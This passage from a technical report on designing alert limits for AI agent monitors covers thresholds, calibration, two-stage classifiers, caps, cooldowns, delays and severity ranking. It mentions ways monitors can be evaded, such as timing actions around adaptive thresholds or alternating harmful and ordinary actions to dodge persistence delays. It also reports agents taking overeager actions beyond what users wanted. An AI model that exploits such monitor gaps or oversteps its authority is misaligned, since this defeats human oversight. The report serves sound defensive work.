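Gao gives this as the alternative to a fixed limit. The values *b* and *c* must reflect how common harmful and harmless cases are, so daily counts are often easier to work with. The value of a prevented harm should also depend on its severity.

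The calculation has to use the extra alerts that a lower threshold brings, because the average over all alerts is misleading. Suppose the invented company blocks sessions automatically, every block works, and the company considers a prevented harm worth 100 false alarms. Removing the limit raises the number of alerts from 56 to 509, which stops 3 more harms but adds 450 false alarms, or 150 for each extra harm stopped. The company should therefore keep the limit, even though the unrestricted monitor averages only about 56 false alarms per harm stopped (500 false alarms for 9 harms). It should lift the limit only if it values a prevented harm at more than 150 false alarms.

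Blocks don't always work, and they can also ruin tasks that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects by running agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. Their monitor predicted whether a task would fail and then either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. Let *p* be the failure rate without the monitor, *r* the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

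*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

The monitor predicted failure very well, but its interventions still cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%. Another agent's success rate hardly changed with the best version of the same monitor. The agents differed in how well they recovered from being interrupted, which no measure of the monitor's accuracy would have shown. On simulated household tasks, an agent that failed 89% of the time had an *r* of about 12% and a *d* of about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, below the agent's actual rate, and intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points, the best statistically significant result of the full test.

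Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before deployment. That is enough to reveal a disaster like the first agent's, but it gives only a rough estimate of *d* when about five tasks succeed. It is also far too small for rare harms. At the invented company, 50 ordinary sessions would most likely include no harmful ones, so the company would have to plant some.

The formula also treats a rescued task and a ruined task as equally important, which is wrong when the harm is serious. If the company's monitor stopped 5 harmful sessions a day and ruined 50 harmless ones, its benefit would equal its damage if stopping one harmful session mattered as much as ruining ten harmless ones.

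### Testing the threshold on harmless cases

A threshold that seems to meet the limit on a small sample may lead to more interventions in use than the limit allows. Suppose a designer tests some harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only higher scores trigger an alert. The false-positive rate on the sample is zero, but the sample may by chance contain none of the harmless cases that score high.

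If the true rate were 5%, each harmless case would have a 95% chance of causing no alert, and *m* independent cases would all cause none with probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 5% therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. For a limit *α* and an accepted chance of error *δ*, the minimum is

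*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

With 95% confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 cases, a 1% limit needs 299, and the invented company's 0.5% limit needs 598.

These are minimums, and a larger sample also lets the monitor catch more. With 59 cases, a single unusual one can push the threshold so high that few harmful cases exceed it. With more cases, the designer can set a lower threshold, at which some harmless cases cause alerts, and still certify the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker guarantee that allows more false alarms. Under it, the rate is guaranteed to be within the limit only on average, over all the samples a designer might have drawn. The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% limit, using Gao's method for the column with 95% confidence.

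| Harmless cases tested | False alarms allowed, with 95% confidence | False alarms allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | No threshold qualifies | 0 |
| 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 372 | 11 | 17 |

With 100 cases, the stricter method allows false alarms on 1% of the sample, and with 372 it allows 3%. A company with few cases therefore gives up some recall to be sure of staying within its limit. It would give up less with a guarantee that holds only on average, but it draws only one sample, and an unlucky one may put it over the limit. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter method when a single violation would be serious and there are enough cases.

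The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. In one of Gao's tests, an agent used customer-management software in a web browser. The recordings contained thousands of steps, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the monitor stayed silent. Its false-positive rate was therefore zero, which Gao rightly did not count as a success.

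The threshold is also reliable only if future traffic resembles the sample. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds that should have held false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% for one monitor and 20% for another. If nothing had changed between the two sets of cases, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. A company should therefore repeat the calibration when its model, tools or customers change.

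### When scores are tied

Many monitors are language models that give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to a large share of harmless cases, even the highest threshold flags all of them, and the monitor can't stay within a small budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found this with two monitors on attacks that plant instructions in a tool's output. The lowest false-positive rates they could reach while still flagging anything were 63% and 86%, so neither could meet the 10% limit.

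Suppose the invented company's monitor gives its top score of 10 to 200 harmless sessions and 7 harmful ones each day. Alerting on all 207 would produce almost four times the budget of 56 alerts, while alerting only on scores above 10 would produce none. A random 56 of the 207 would be expected to include only about two harmful sessions, compared with six when the scores were fine enough to rank the sessions.

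The designer needs a way to separate the tied cases. Averaging several scores for the same behaviour gives finer-grained results, but it takes several times as much compute and doesn't help with cases that score 10 every time. Alternatively, a slower, more careful monitor could re-examine only the tied cases. Before committing to a small intervention budget, the designer should measure what share of harmless cases gets the top score.

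### Comparing monitors at the budget

Developers often summarise a monitor's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless when few interventions are allowed. If every harmful case scores higher than 94% of the harmless cases but lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94. Yet at a 5% limit the monitor catches no harmful cases, because the highest-scoring harmless cases use up all the allowed interventions.

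Gao found an example in practice with a monitor that predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction. The monitor read a small language model's internal activations just after the model had seen the instruction. Its AUROC on individual attempts was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at its 5% setting and 4 at its 10% setting.

Part of the gap arose because Gao grouped ten attempts at each task into one case. A harmless case then had ten chances to produce a high score, which pushed the threshold up. In a later check with a single attempt per case, a related monitor that also read the text caught 2 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 1 of 38 with all ten attempts. The test was small, used only one model, and had slightly fewer harmful cases than Gao's minimum of 40.

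Monitors of this kind can do much better. In Gao's other tests, one with an AUROC of 0.96 caught 64% of high-stakes requests at its 5% setting, and one with an AUROC of 0.93 caught 72% of the requests that a model would go on to refuse. Both are useful, but a reader who saw only the AUROCs would probably have expected them to catch more.

The monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice at a given limit. When Gao trained one monitor to do well at low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where recall dropped from 72% to 57%. Designers should therefore compare monitors at the exact limit they plan to use.

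### Monitors built around a false-alarm limit

Some recent monitors start from the limit. In Schirmer and colleagues' deliberately simple design, a second model scores the output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. The team sets that threshold from the whole sequence, so it already accounts for compounding over steps.

The method kept false alarms within the chosen limit on mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. It raised alarms earlier than a more elaborate statistical test, but that test caught more of the wrong answers on the mathematics problems.

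The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical calibration, which can keep a poor monitor within its limit but can't make it detect more harm. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs when the scoring model had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose safety model. Using the main model's own confidence instead of a scoring model took almost no extra compute, but at a 30% false-alarm limit it cut recall on mathematical errors from above 90% to about 50%.

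The final monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used seven readable rules that a program had learned from past runs. The rules were built from conditions such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. Each step that matches a rule raises a running total of evidence by about 6.5%, and each step without a match lowers it by about 23%. The monitor stops the run when the total reaches 100 times its starting value, which takes at least 73 matching steps.

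In a test on 120 software-repair tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It reduced the text the agent processed by 34%. People can read the rules and argue with them, which is an advantage over a bare score. However, 3 of 22 is a false-positive rate of 13.6%, and with so few successful runs the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 35%. At 13.6%, the invented company would stop more than 1,300 harmless sessions a day. The method suits agents that waste money by repeating themselves for hours, where failure is common and a late stop still saves money, but it would be far too slow for an agent about to delete a database.

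### Adding a second stage

A company can also use two monitors in sequence, one that uses little compute and flags readily, and a more thorough one that re-examines whatever the first flags. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic instructs the first stage to lean towards blocking and to output only yes or no on whether to block. If the output is yes, the second stage processes the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

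Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

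The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks but more than doubles the misses. With the first stage alone, a session of ten independent harmless actions has a 59% chance of at least one mistaken block, which is so high that an agent could hardly work. Adding the second stage lowers that chance to 4%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 mistaken blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it avoids about 8,100 mistaken blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. Since mistaken blocks do little harm here, a company whose agents can reach production databases might reasonably want a stricter second stage. The 17% represents only about 9 of 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be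 anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and two rival agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed. Both error rates were far higher than in Anthropic's own tests, but the comparison puts the classifier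 at a disadvantage because many requests didn't say whose files or jobs the agent could touch. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

The team then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the classifier judge the same actions again. Its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of mistaken blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Those sentences contained the rules the researchers used to mark the answers, so ordinary instructions would probably help less. Anthropic also reports that giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic gives no matching figure for mistaken blocks.

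After a change to the monitor, both the miss rate and the rate of mistaken blocks need checking. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the stronger model had refused to answer every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another set of tasks, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

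## Spreading interventions over time: caps, cooldowns and delays

With a budget of 56 interventions a day, the company still has to choose which alerts to act on. It usually has to decide as soon as an alert arrives, without knowing which alerts will come later that day. If it uses a poor rule to decide, it can stay within its budget and still let through most of the harms its monitor detected.

### The same four alerts under five limits

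Suppose one agent session produces alerts at 9:00, 9:04, 9:10 and 9:50, and only the last two concern real harm. A designer might limit the interventions in any of these ways:

- A fixed cap allows two interventions an hour. A counter starts at zero on the hour and rises with each intervention. Once it reaches two, the system suppresses every alert until 10:00.
- A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a set rate up to a ceiling. This one starts full with two tokens and gains one every half-hour if it has room. Each intervention uses a token, and the system suppresses any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty.
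- A cooldown starts a 30-minute clock at each intervention. The system suppresses alerts of the same kind until the clock runs out.
- A persistence delay allows an intervention only if another alert came in the previous five minutes.
- Grouping opens a 15-minute window at the first alert, then sends a reviewer one message listing everything that arrived in the window.

| Alert | Fixed cap | Token bucket | Cooldown | Persistence delay | Grouping |
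|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, harmless | Intervention | Intervention | Intervention | Suppressed | Reported at 9:15 |
| 9:04, harmless | Intervention | Intervention | Suppressed | Intervention | Reported at 9:15 |
| 9:10, harmful | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed | Reported at 9:15 |
| 9:50, harmful | Suppressed | Intervention | Intervention | Suppressed | Reported at 10:05 |

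Different times would give different results, but each limit lets through a different kind of harm. A fixed cap lets through harms late in the period, and a token bucket lets through harms late in a burst. A cooldown lets through harms that closely follow an intervention, while a persistence delay lets through brief or isolated ones. Grouping suppresses nothing, but the 9:50 harm reaches the reviewer 15 minutes late.

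### Filling a cap in arrival order

None of these rules uses the monitor's score, which lets many harms through when alerts far outnumber interventions. If the invented company's 509 daily alerts arrive evenly around the clock, a cap of 56 runs out at about 2:40 in the morning. The first 56 alerts are in effect a random sample of the day's alerts. They include about one harmful session on average, and none on roughly one day in three. If the reviewer acts on 90% of true alerts, as before, the company stops about 0.9 harms a day, compared with 5.4 when the interventions go to the alerts with the highest scores.

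A token bucket is no better at selecting high-scoring alerts. To allow 56 interventions a day, it gains a token about every 26 minutes, while an alert arrives about every 3 minutes. The bucket is therefore almost always empty, and each new token goes to the next alert, whatever its score.

The bucket does solve a different problem, which is that a daily cap resetting at midnight allows 56 interventions just before midnight and another 56 just after. A token bucket limits interventions in any period to roughly its ceiling plus the tokens it gains in that period. With a ceiling of 8 and a gain of 56 tokens a day, the reviewer would face at most about 64 interventions in any 24 hours. A higher ceiling lets the monitor respond to more real harms in a burst, but it also allows a larger burst of false alarms.

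One noisy source, like the hospital monitor that raised 1,430 alarms in five hours, can also use up everybody's allowance under a shared cap or bucket. Counting each source separately contains the problem. The *Thresholding Keywords* section of the manual for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, describes alert limits that engineers can apply by source, destination, rule or connection. An AI company could likewise count by user or session, but would still need an overall limit to protect its reviewers.

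### Choosing by score without seeing the future

The company can rank the whole day's alerts and keep the top 56 if the reviewer reads them the next morning. But if an intervention has to happen in time to stop an agent, the company needs a rule it can apply to each alert as it arrives.

The simplest method is a fixed score threshold, set from past traffic so that about 56 alerts a day exceed it. The number varies from day to day, so if the company also enforces a hard cap of 56, it suppresses high-scoring alerts late on busy days and leaves interventions unused on quiet ones. With random arrivals, the cap would suppress an average of about three alerts a day that had cleared the threshold. About one in nine of those would be real, so the cap would let through roughly one more harm every three days.

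A better rule moves the bar according to how much of the budget is left. The principle is easiest to see with a single remaining intervention, or slot. Suppose three more alerts will arrive before the budget resets. Each has a value between 0 and 1, representing the harm that an intervention would prevent, and all values in that range are equally likely. The company learns each value only when the alert arrives and can't return to one it has passed over. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019), in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, credit the classic version of this problem to Moser in 1956. The solution works backwards from the last alert:

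1. The company should always accept the third alert, because nothing comes after it. Its average value is 0.5.
2. Skipping the second alert is therefore worth 0.5, so the company should accept it only if its value is above 0.5.
3. Half the time the second alert clears that bar, with an average value of 0.75. Otherwise the company moves on to the third, worth 0.5 on average. Skipping the first alert is therefore worth the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625, so the company should accept the first alert only if its value is above 0.625.

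In general, if *v* is the value of waiting when a certain number of alerts remain, then with one more alert to come the value of waiting is

½(1 + *v*²)

*The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) gives this formula for a seller who must choose among bids before a deadline. Before any of the three alerts arrives, the slot is worth ½(1 + 0.625²), or about 0.695. Always accepting the first alert would yield 0.5 on average, and choosing the best alert in hindsight would yield 0.75, so the moving threshold achieves more than three-quarters of the possible improvement over accepting the first alert.

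The threshold is higher when more alerts are still to come. The first of ten alerts has to exceed 0.85. When there are many alerts, the rule uses the slot about a third of the way through the period on average (Gnedin, 2026, *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*). The timing varies widely, and in about a quarter of periods the slot is still unused at the halfway point.

A company rarely knows exactly how many alerts are coming. Katriel solves the case in which they arrive at random at a known average rate. If an unused slot is worth nothing and *m* is the number of alerts expected before the deadline, the bar is

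*m* / (*m* + 2)

With an average of two alerts an hour, the bar is 0.83 five hours before the reset, 0.5 one hour before and 0.2 fifteen minutes before. It is lower than it would be if the number of alerts were known, because another alert may not come before the reset.

Uniform values simplify the calculation, but the values of alerts in practice are far more uneven. At the invented company, about 11% of the 56 highest-scoring alerts are real, compared with less than 1% of the other 453. If the company can only tell these two grades apart, it should keep its last slot for a high-scoring alert unless no more alerts are due before the reset. Katriel's general method works for any distribution of values, so the company could calculate its bars from past alerts if it can reasonably estimate how much harm each score represents.

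With many slots, the company can divide the slots it has left by the number of alerts it still expects. At the start of the day that is 56 out of 509, so it intervenes on alerts whose scores fall in the top 11% of past traffic. If it has used only 20 slots by noon, it has 36 left for about 254 alerts and can lower the threshold to the top 14%. If it has used 40, it has only 16 left and has to raise the threshold to the top 6%.

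*Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) proves that a rule of this type does almost as well as perfect hindsight. The expected gap stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of alerts or the size of the budget. Under rules that don't adapt to what has happened so far, the gap generally grows with the square root of the number of alerts. The proof requires a finite set of possible values, which suits a monitor that scores from 1 to 10.

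It also requires independent values from a known distribution, which is less realistic for safety alerts. If a coordinated attack uses 50 slots before noon, the rule raises the threshold for the afternoon, when more of the same attack may be coming. The company then needs an exemption for severe alerts or a reviewer who can work beyond the budget. Users who learn how the threshold changes could also time their actions around it.

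### What budgets cost AI agents that ask questions

The closest experiment with AI agents limited their clarifying questions rather than safety interventions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as agents on customer-service and shopping tasks. Other language models played the customers, who revealed some preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

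Limits of one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of the task reward, the benchmark's score for doing the task correctly, and reduced a measure of the burden on users by 36% to 73%. That measure rose with every question, and rose more if the question was hard to read or not worth asking.

The 86% to 94% range understates how much the budgets reduced the benefit of asking, because agents that asked nothing already earned most of the reward. Agents limited to one question kept 49% of the extra reward that came from asking, those limited to two kept 71%, and those limited to three kept 80%. The first question added far more than the third, presumably because the agents knew their budget and could ask their most important question first. A safety monitor can't choose the order in which harms appear, so a small cap on its interventions would probably preserve less of their benefit.

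A missed question also has different consequences. An agent that doesn't ask may buy a shirt in the wrong size, which the customer can return. Zhang and colleagues also exempted exchanges the task rules required, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a company could safely limit an agent to three approval requests.

Two findings are still useful for designing limits. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, so a company that needs to guarantee a limit should enforce it in software. When agents checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13% under the same budget, with little loss of reward. The same check without that record lowered reward for the same burden. A system that limits repeated interventions also needs a record of what the user has already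 decided.

### How a cooldown fails when harms cluster

A cooldown assumes that a second alert soon after the first adds little. This is often true of repeats, but a new harmful event can also begin during the cooldown. If such events arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of at least one during a cooldown of *T* hours is

1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)

With 0.1 events an hour and a 30-minute cooldown, λ*T* is 0.05 and the probability is about 5%. With 2 events an hour, λ*T* is 1 and the probability is 63%.

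| Harmful events an hour | 5-minute cooldown | 30-minute cooldown | 2-hour cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 15% | 63% | 98% |

Cooldowns are riskiest when harms cluster, because the rate of harmful events just after an intervention may then be far above average. This calculation should use that rate. Suppose ordinary sessions have 0.1 harmful events an hour, but sessions in which a planted instruction has taken over the agent have 2. A designer who used the ordinary rate would expect a 5% risk of a harmful event during the cooldown, but the risk in the sessions that had been taken over would be 63%.

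Hospital alarms cluster. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully simulated alarms for low blood oxygen using data from 962 intensive-care patient records in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (2016). At one common setting, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms, while 21% had more than one an hour. A burst of alarms may mean only that the patient is moving, or that the patient is getting worse, and a long cooldown would treat both cases the same way.

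The scope of a cooldown matters as much as its length. If the invented company applied one 30-minute cooldown to all its sessions, about 44 of its 509 daily alerts would lead to interventions. Those 44 would include less than one harmful session a day on average, because one user's false alarm would block interventions for everyone else during the cooldown. A separate cooldown for each session and each kind of harm avoids this, but it reduces interventions less.

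The designer also has to decide whether a suppressed alert restarts the cooldown. If it does, an alert every 20 minutes keeps a 30-minute cooldown running indefinitely, so a harm that continues all day triggers only one intervention. The cooldown should therefore run from the last intervention.

A cooldown on notifications does not have to stop automatic protection. When Suricata limits its alerts, rules that drop or reject traffic still apply to every matching packet. Likewise, a company could tell the user once that it is blocking an agent's file uploads, then keep blocking them silently for the next half-hour.

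There is little direct evidence on cooldowns for AI agents. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches an agent retry a task it has failed and adds corrections when it drifts off course. The system spaces out its interventions, removes duplicate reminders and allows at most three reminders of one type per run. In a test on 83 failed banking tasks, the agent completed 13 tasks with these live corrections that it had not completed with written guidance alone, but failed 3 that it had completed with guidance alone.

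The 13 rescued tasks averaged 11.3 interventions each, and the 3 lost tasks averaged 29.3. This fits the idea that frequent corrections derail an agent, but the monitor may also intervene more often in difficult runs, and three lost tasks is a very small sample. Zhao and colleagues compared the whole system against a baseline without live corrections, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the cooldown. The result also concerns agents that failed at ordinary tasks, where unneeded corrections make up a larger share of the risk than they would with an agent causing serious harm.

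### What persistence delays remove

Most of the data on persistence delays comes from pulse oximeters, which use a sensor on a finger or toe to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The reading often drops for a few seconds because the patient has moved. A short delay can keep these drops from setting off an alarm.

In 44,900 hours of readings, Lansdowne and colleagues counted an alarm whenever the reading stayed below a threshold for a set time. A threshold of 88% with a 25-second delay produced 62% fewer alarms than a threshold of 90% with a 15-second delay. Both settings changed, so the extra ten seconds account for only part of the reduction. The remaining alarms were also more likely to be for lasting drops, as 27% ended within a minute, compared with 71% at the original setting.

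The simulation did not measure whether patients would have been safe. Lansdowne and colleagues couldn't tell which drops needed treatment, or whether the looser settings would have delayed or prevented a nurse's response. The recordings also came from patients whose nurses were responding to the real alarms. If an alarm had come later, or not at all, some of those patients might have got worse in ways the recordings don't show.

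Other studies also found that delays greatly reduced alarms. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* (2015), Welch, Kanter and colleagues, who worked for a maker of patient monitors, simulated alarms from 94,575 hours of general-ward data. With the alarm threshold at 85% oxygen saturation, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduced low-oxygen alarms by 44%. They did not assess whether the suppressed alarms had needed action. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson) summarises a study in which a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no effective action.

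Alarms are easy to reduce if missed problems aren't counted. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* estimated alarms for 20 infants with lung disease who wore oximeters at home. The median was 23.1 alarms per eight hours with an oxygen saturation threshold of 90% and no delay, and less than one with a threshold of 80% and a 15-second delay. The second setting would not trigger an alarm for an infant whose oxygen saturation stayed at 82% all night.

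*Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998) did count true alarms, in a simulation using data from 200 patients recovering from surgery. At a threshold of 90% oxygen saturation, there were 1,535 alarms, of which 830 were for real drops in oxygen and 705 were false. A 6-second delay removed almost half the alarms, and an 18-second delay removed about 82%. The longer delay left about 276 alarms, so even if all of them were true, it removed at least 554 of the 830 true alarms. Many of the drops behind those alarms were probably too short to matter.

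The best evidence of harm comes from an earlier experiment with thresholds. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, randomly assigned 647 recovery-room patients to an alarm threshold of 90% or 85%. The lower threshold reduced alarms from 1,007 to 395, but it also left more patients short of oxygen, presumably because staff came later or not at all. In that group, 20% of patients had oxygen saturation at or below 90% for more than a minute, compared with 11% in the other group, and 6% had drops to 85% or below, compared with 2%.

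The researchers calculated that a 15-second delay at the 90% threshold would have removed about as many alarms as the lower threshold did. They did not try the delay on patients, so its effect on them is unknown. One reason to prefer the delay is that a patient whose oxygen settles at 87% would still set off the alarm, 15 seconds late, whereas with an 85% threshold it would never sound. A delay does limited damage when the harm outlasts it and can still be reversed.

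Agents often cause harm that meets neither condition, such as deleting a database, and an alert that has to last 15 seconds is useless against it. Even for slower harms, a fixed delay holds back alerts for the worst cases as long as for the mildest. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on setting alerts for online services, gives the example of a one-hour delay. The alert for a total outage would come after an hour, just as it would for a slight rise in errors, and by then the outage would have used up 140% of the failures allowed in a month.

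Google also warns that the timer restarts whenever the signal returns to normal, even for a moment, so a service that alternates between failing and working may never trigger an alert. Google recommends against such delays for this type of alert. An agent that mixes harmful and ordinary actions could escape a monitor in the same way, even unintentionally.

### Counting repeats and smoothing scores

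For agents, counting actions often makes more sense than counting seconds. For the earlier monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per action, requiring two flags before an intervention would cut the chance of a mistaken intervention in a ten-action session from 40% to 9%. If the monitor flags each harmful action 90% of the time, the rule would still catch 97% of sessions with three harmful actions. But it would catch a session with a single harmful action only if the monitor also raised a false alarm in that session. The rule therefore suits harms that take several steps, but is dangerous for harms that take only one. It also does little to prevent mistaken interventions when repeated false alarms have a common cause.

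Smoothing avoids the problem of a timer that restarts. Instead of requiring several high scores in a row, the monitor keeps a running average in which recent scores count most. Zhao and colleagues used one when measuring how far an agent had drifted from its task. In its standard form, with their setting, the formula is

new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average

Their system could intervene when the average passed 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for actions that only gathered information and 0.50 for everything else. If the average starts at 0 and the agent then scores 1, the highest possible drift, three times in a row, the average rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. It passes the 0.35 and 0.50 thresholds at the second score and the 0.55 threshold at the third. If the scores instead alternate between 1 and 0, the average passes 0.50 at the fifth action, whereas a rule requiring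 two high scores in a row would never trigger.

The example also shows that a single extreme score after a clean history may not trigger an intervention, even with the lower threshold for destructive actions. This matters less in *AgentTether*, because other checks test directly for unexpected destructive actions. However, the system examines an action only after the software tool has run, so it can steer what the agent does next but cannot prevent the first deletion. A safety monitor that has to prevent that deletion should check the unsmoothed score before the action runs, and use the average only for gradual drift.

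### Grouping repeats and ordering the limits

Grouping depends on a rule for which alerts belong together. The reviewer still receives a stream of near-identical messages if the rule is too narrow, and can miss a real harm among false alarms if it is too broad. Suppose an agent runs the same clean-up script twenty times, nineteen times on test data and once on customers' records, and the system groups the alerts by the script's name. A reviewer who opens three of them at random has a 15% chance of seeing the one that matters. Adding the affected data to the grouping rule would separate that alert. Putting the highest score at the top of each message would also help if the monitor had scored that alert above the others.

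To avoid delays in reporting a new problem, the system can send the first alert immediately and collect only the repeats into a later message. If a later alert scores much higher than the others in its group, it should probably trigger a new message, since the reviewer may have judged the group from the milder alerts.

Companies will often combine several limits, and their order changes the result. If a cap counts alerts before grouping, forty repeats of one fault use up forty of the day's 56 slots, but if grouping comes first, they use one. A cooldown can similarly interfere with a rule that counts repeats. If the system discards alerts during the cooldown, the count misses the repeats that would have shown a problem to be persistent. The monitor should therefore keep scoring and counting during a cooldown, even when it interrupts nobody.

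## How severity should decide what a limit may hold back

A monitor's score usually reflects how likely a harm is, not how bad it would be. A limit that keeps the highest-scoring alerts can therefore use up its interventions on minor harms that are almost certain and hold back an alert about a possible disaster. To avoid this, the designer has to rank alerts by how much harm an intervention is likely to prevent.

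### Ranking alerts by preventable harm

Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns real harm, *s* the severity of that harm, *e* the chance that intervening prevents it, and *c* the cost of the intervention. The value of intervening is then

*p* × *s* × *e* − *c*

Severity and cost need the same unit, such as the number of mistaken blocks the company would accept to avoid the harm.

Suppose one alert indicates a 5% chance that an agent is about to delete customer records, a harm of size 100. Another indicates a 60% chance that an agent is about to overwrite a draft, a harm of size 1. If every intervention works and has no downsides, acting on the first alert prevents an expected harm of 5, and acting on the second prevents 0.6. A monitor that ranks alerts by probability would still put the second alert first.

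The chance that intervening works can change which alert ranks higher. If intervening works 90% of the time, the deletion alert is worth 4.4 and the draft alert 0.44, after subtracting 0.1 from each for the intervention itself. But if the deletion usually finishes before anyone opens the alert, and intervening works only 10% of the time, the deletion alert's value falls to 0.4, just below the draft alert's.

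This chance depends heavily on who or what responds. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives one in ten as the typical rate to assume for an operator failing to take the right action in a well-designed plant, and says exceptional care may lower it to one in a hundred. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse, stopping only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. At those rates, and before subtracting costs, the deletion alert is worth about 0.7 as an approval request and 4.5 as an automatic block.

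The formula also gives a threshold for each level of severity. Intervening is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/(*s* × *e*), so with the same cost and a 90% chance of success, the company should act on a harm of size 1 when its probability exceeds 11% and on a harm of size 100 when it exceeds 0.11%. Zhao and colleagues gave their agent monitor thresholds that are much closer together, 0.35 for destructive actions and 0.55 for gathering information. Those thresholds apply to scores that measure how far an action has strayed from the task, not to probabilities. If they were probabilities, they would imply that a destructive mistake is only about 1.6 times as bad as a needless search. Before using the formula, a company has to convert scores into probabilities by checking how often past alerts with a given score proved real.

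If some cases take longer to review than others, the company should rank them by value per minute. Six five-minute cases worth 1 each should come before one half-hour case worth 3. The ranking should also account for urgency. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), written for offshore oil and gas platforms, ranks alarms by the severity of what the operator could prevent and by the time left to prevent it. If an alert would leave a person no time to act, only an automatic block can help.

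### One budget, several budgets or an exemption

A designer can build severity into a limit in three ways. They can set one budget for all alerts and give the most valuable alerts priority. They can give each severity tier its own budget. Or they can exempt the top tier, so that no budget suppresses a severe alert.

This example covers a day with 100 alerts and a budget of 20 interventions. Ten alerts are severe, with a 5% chance of a harm of 100. Thirty are moderate, with a 20% chance of a harm of 10, and sixty are minor, with a 60% chance of a harm of 1. The separate budgets allow 8 severe, 8 moderate and 4 minor interventions. The last column adds 30 alerts from a faulty detector, which look exactly like the severe ones but involve no danger. The figures assume that every intervention works.

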